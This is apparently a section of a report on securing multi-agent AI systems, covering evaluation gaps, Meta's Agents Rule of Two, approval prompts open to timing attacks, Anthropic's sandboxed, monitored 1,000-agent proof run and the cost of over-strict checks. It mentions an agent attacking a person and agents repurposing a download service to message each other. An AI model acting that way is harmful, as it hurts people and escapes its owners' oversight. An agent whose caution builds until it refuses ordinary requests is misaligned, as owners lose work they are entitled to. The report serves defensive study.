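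Researchers have tested recovery less directly than prevention or containment, according to Yang and colleagues. Of the 44 evaluations they audited, 42 studied an attack or failure, but only 16 of those also tested a defence. Thirteen evaluations calculated an "attack success rate", but they counted different things, such as messages, agents or whole runs, so Paul and Nandy's 4.2% can't be ranked against a figure from another benchmark. Twenty evaluations examined full records of what the agents did, but only one of these mapped how events depended on each other. An owner would need such a map to trace the damage.

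The largest gap in testing is in open systems. In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the same agents took part from start to finish. In the other two, agents could create new agents, but under a single administrator. These tests provide little evidence about how to admit an unknown agent, adjust trust in it over time or remove its access, which are everyday problems for a personal agent.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains why results from closed teams may not transfer. It distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The owner of a closed team can require every agent to sign its messages, but in an open environment the owner can only decide how to handle unsigned messages.

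### Rules and safeguards in use

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a simple way to limit permissions. Moen (2025) reported on it that November in *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. *Agents Rule of Two* says an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If it needs all three, a human must approve. Unlike Willison's lethal trifecta, the rule also covers deleted files and unwanted purchases.

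Meta claims that the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks when agents follow it. That is right for some harms, such as data theft, but an agent with only two of the three properties can still hurt someone. The agent MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh without private data, so the rule as stated would not have required approval. Summer Yue's inbox agent had all three properties and was told to wait for her approval, but the software lost that instruction.

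An owner who receives an approval request still has to understand it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a screen might show "Update customer record" when the action rewrites a live database, and that a job involving five agents can produce five requests in a row. They also describe systems that approve requests automatically if nobody answers in time, which an attacker could exploit by sending a request when the owner is unlikely to answer, such as on a Friday evening.

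Anthropic relied on automatic checks for a much larger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, connected only to a shared code repository, a shared database and a gateway that passed requests to the model. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions. The sandboxes already contained the mathematical software, so the agents didn't need a download service like the one OpenAI's agents turned into a message board.

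The proof shows that a very large team of agents can do difficult work under tight restrictions, but it doesn't measure how many attacks those restrictions would stop. Agents doing mathematics are also unusually easy to confine, because they need little from outside and a program can check their answer. A personal agent couldn't book a table without internet access. Anthropic's agents couldn't reach strangers, but they could leave notes for each other in the database, so one agent's mistake could still spread.

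Common standards are at an earlier stage. In spring 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still collecting views for its AI Agent Standards Initiative. The law firm Pillsbury describes planned listening sessions with people from finance, health care and education, and a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. NIST intended feedback from the sessions to inform later standards and possible guidance.

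In their response to a NIST request for information, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 existing security frameworks against a list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems, drawn up with help from an AI model. The highest-scoring framework, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, covered 65.3%. The score reflects whether a framework addresses a threat, not whether its advice works. The 16 frameworks gave the least attention to unpredictable behaviour and data leaks.

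### The cost of suspicion

An owner could prevent nearly every attack by having the agent refuse nearly everything. Whether a particular check is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and what a mistake costs. It pays for itself when

q(a₀ − a₁)L > (1 − q)fC.

q is the share of messages that are hostile, a₀ and a₁ are the success rates of attacks without and with the check, and f is the share of honest messages the check blocks. L is the loss from a successful attack, and C is the loss from blocking an honest message.

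Paul and Nandy's content checks cut the success rate of attacks through tools from 43% to 9.5% and blocked 2.3% of honest material. If one message in 1,000 is hostile, the checks are worth having when a successful attack does at least 69 times as much harm as blocking an honest message. If one in 100 is hostile, the figure is about 7. The harm from an emptied bank account, compared with that from a delayed newsletter, easily exceeds both thresholds. The harm from a small leak may not, if the blocked message could be a hospital changing an appointment. This is a reason to apply strict checks to payments and deletions, and lighter ones to news summaries.

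A strict rule can also work against a legitimate owner, as it would have for Andy with Doug if a thief had really taken his accounts. Signed messages would make this worse for an owner who loses the phone that holds the key. Andy could register a second key in advance and keep it somewhere safe, though a thief might then look for that one.

Suspicion can build up within a single agent as well. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, lists "caution that builds up" among the behaviours they may need to manage. Written warnings against spreading messages could similarly make an agent wary of ordinary requests to forward something.

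The owner can set separate rules for what peer agents may report and what they may authorise. Any agent on the team might be free to report that a flat's roof is about to fail, while none can authorise buying another flat. A helpful peer could then change the group's decision without gaining control of the owner's money.
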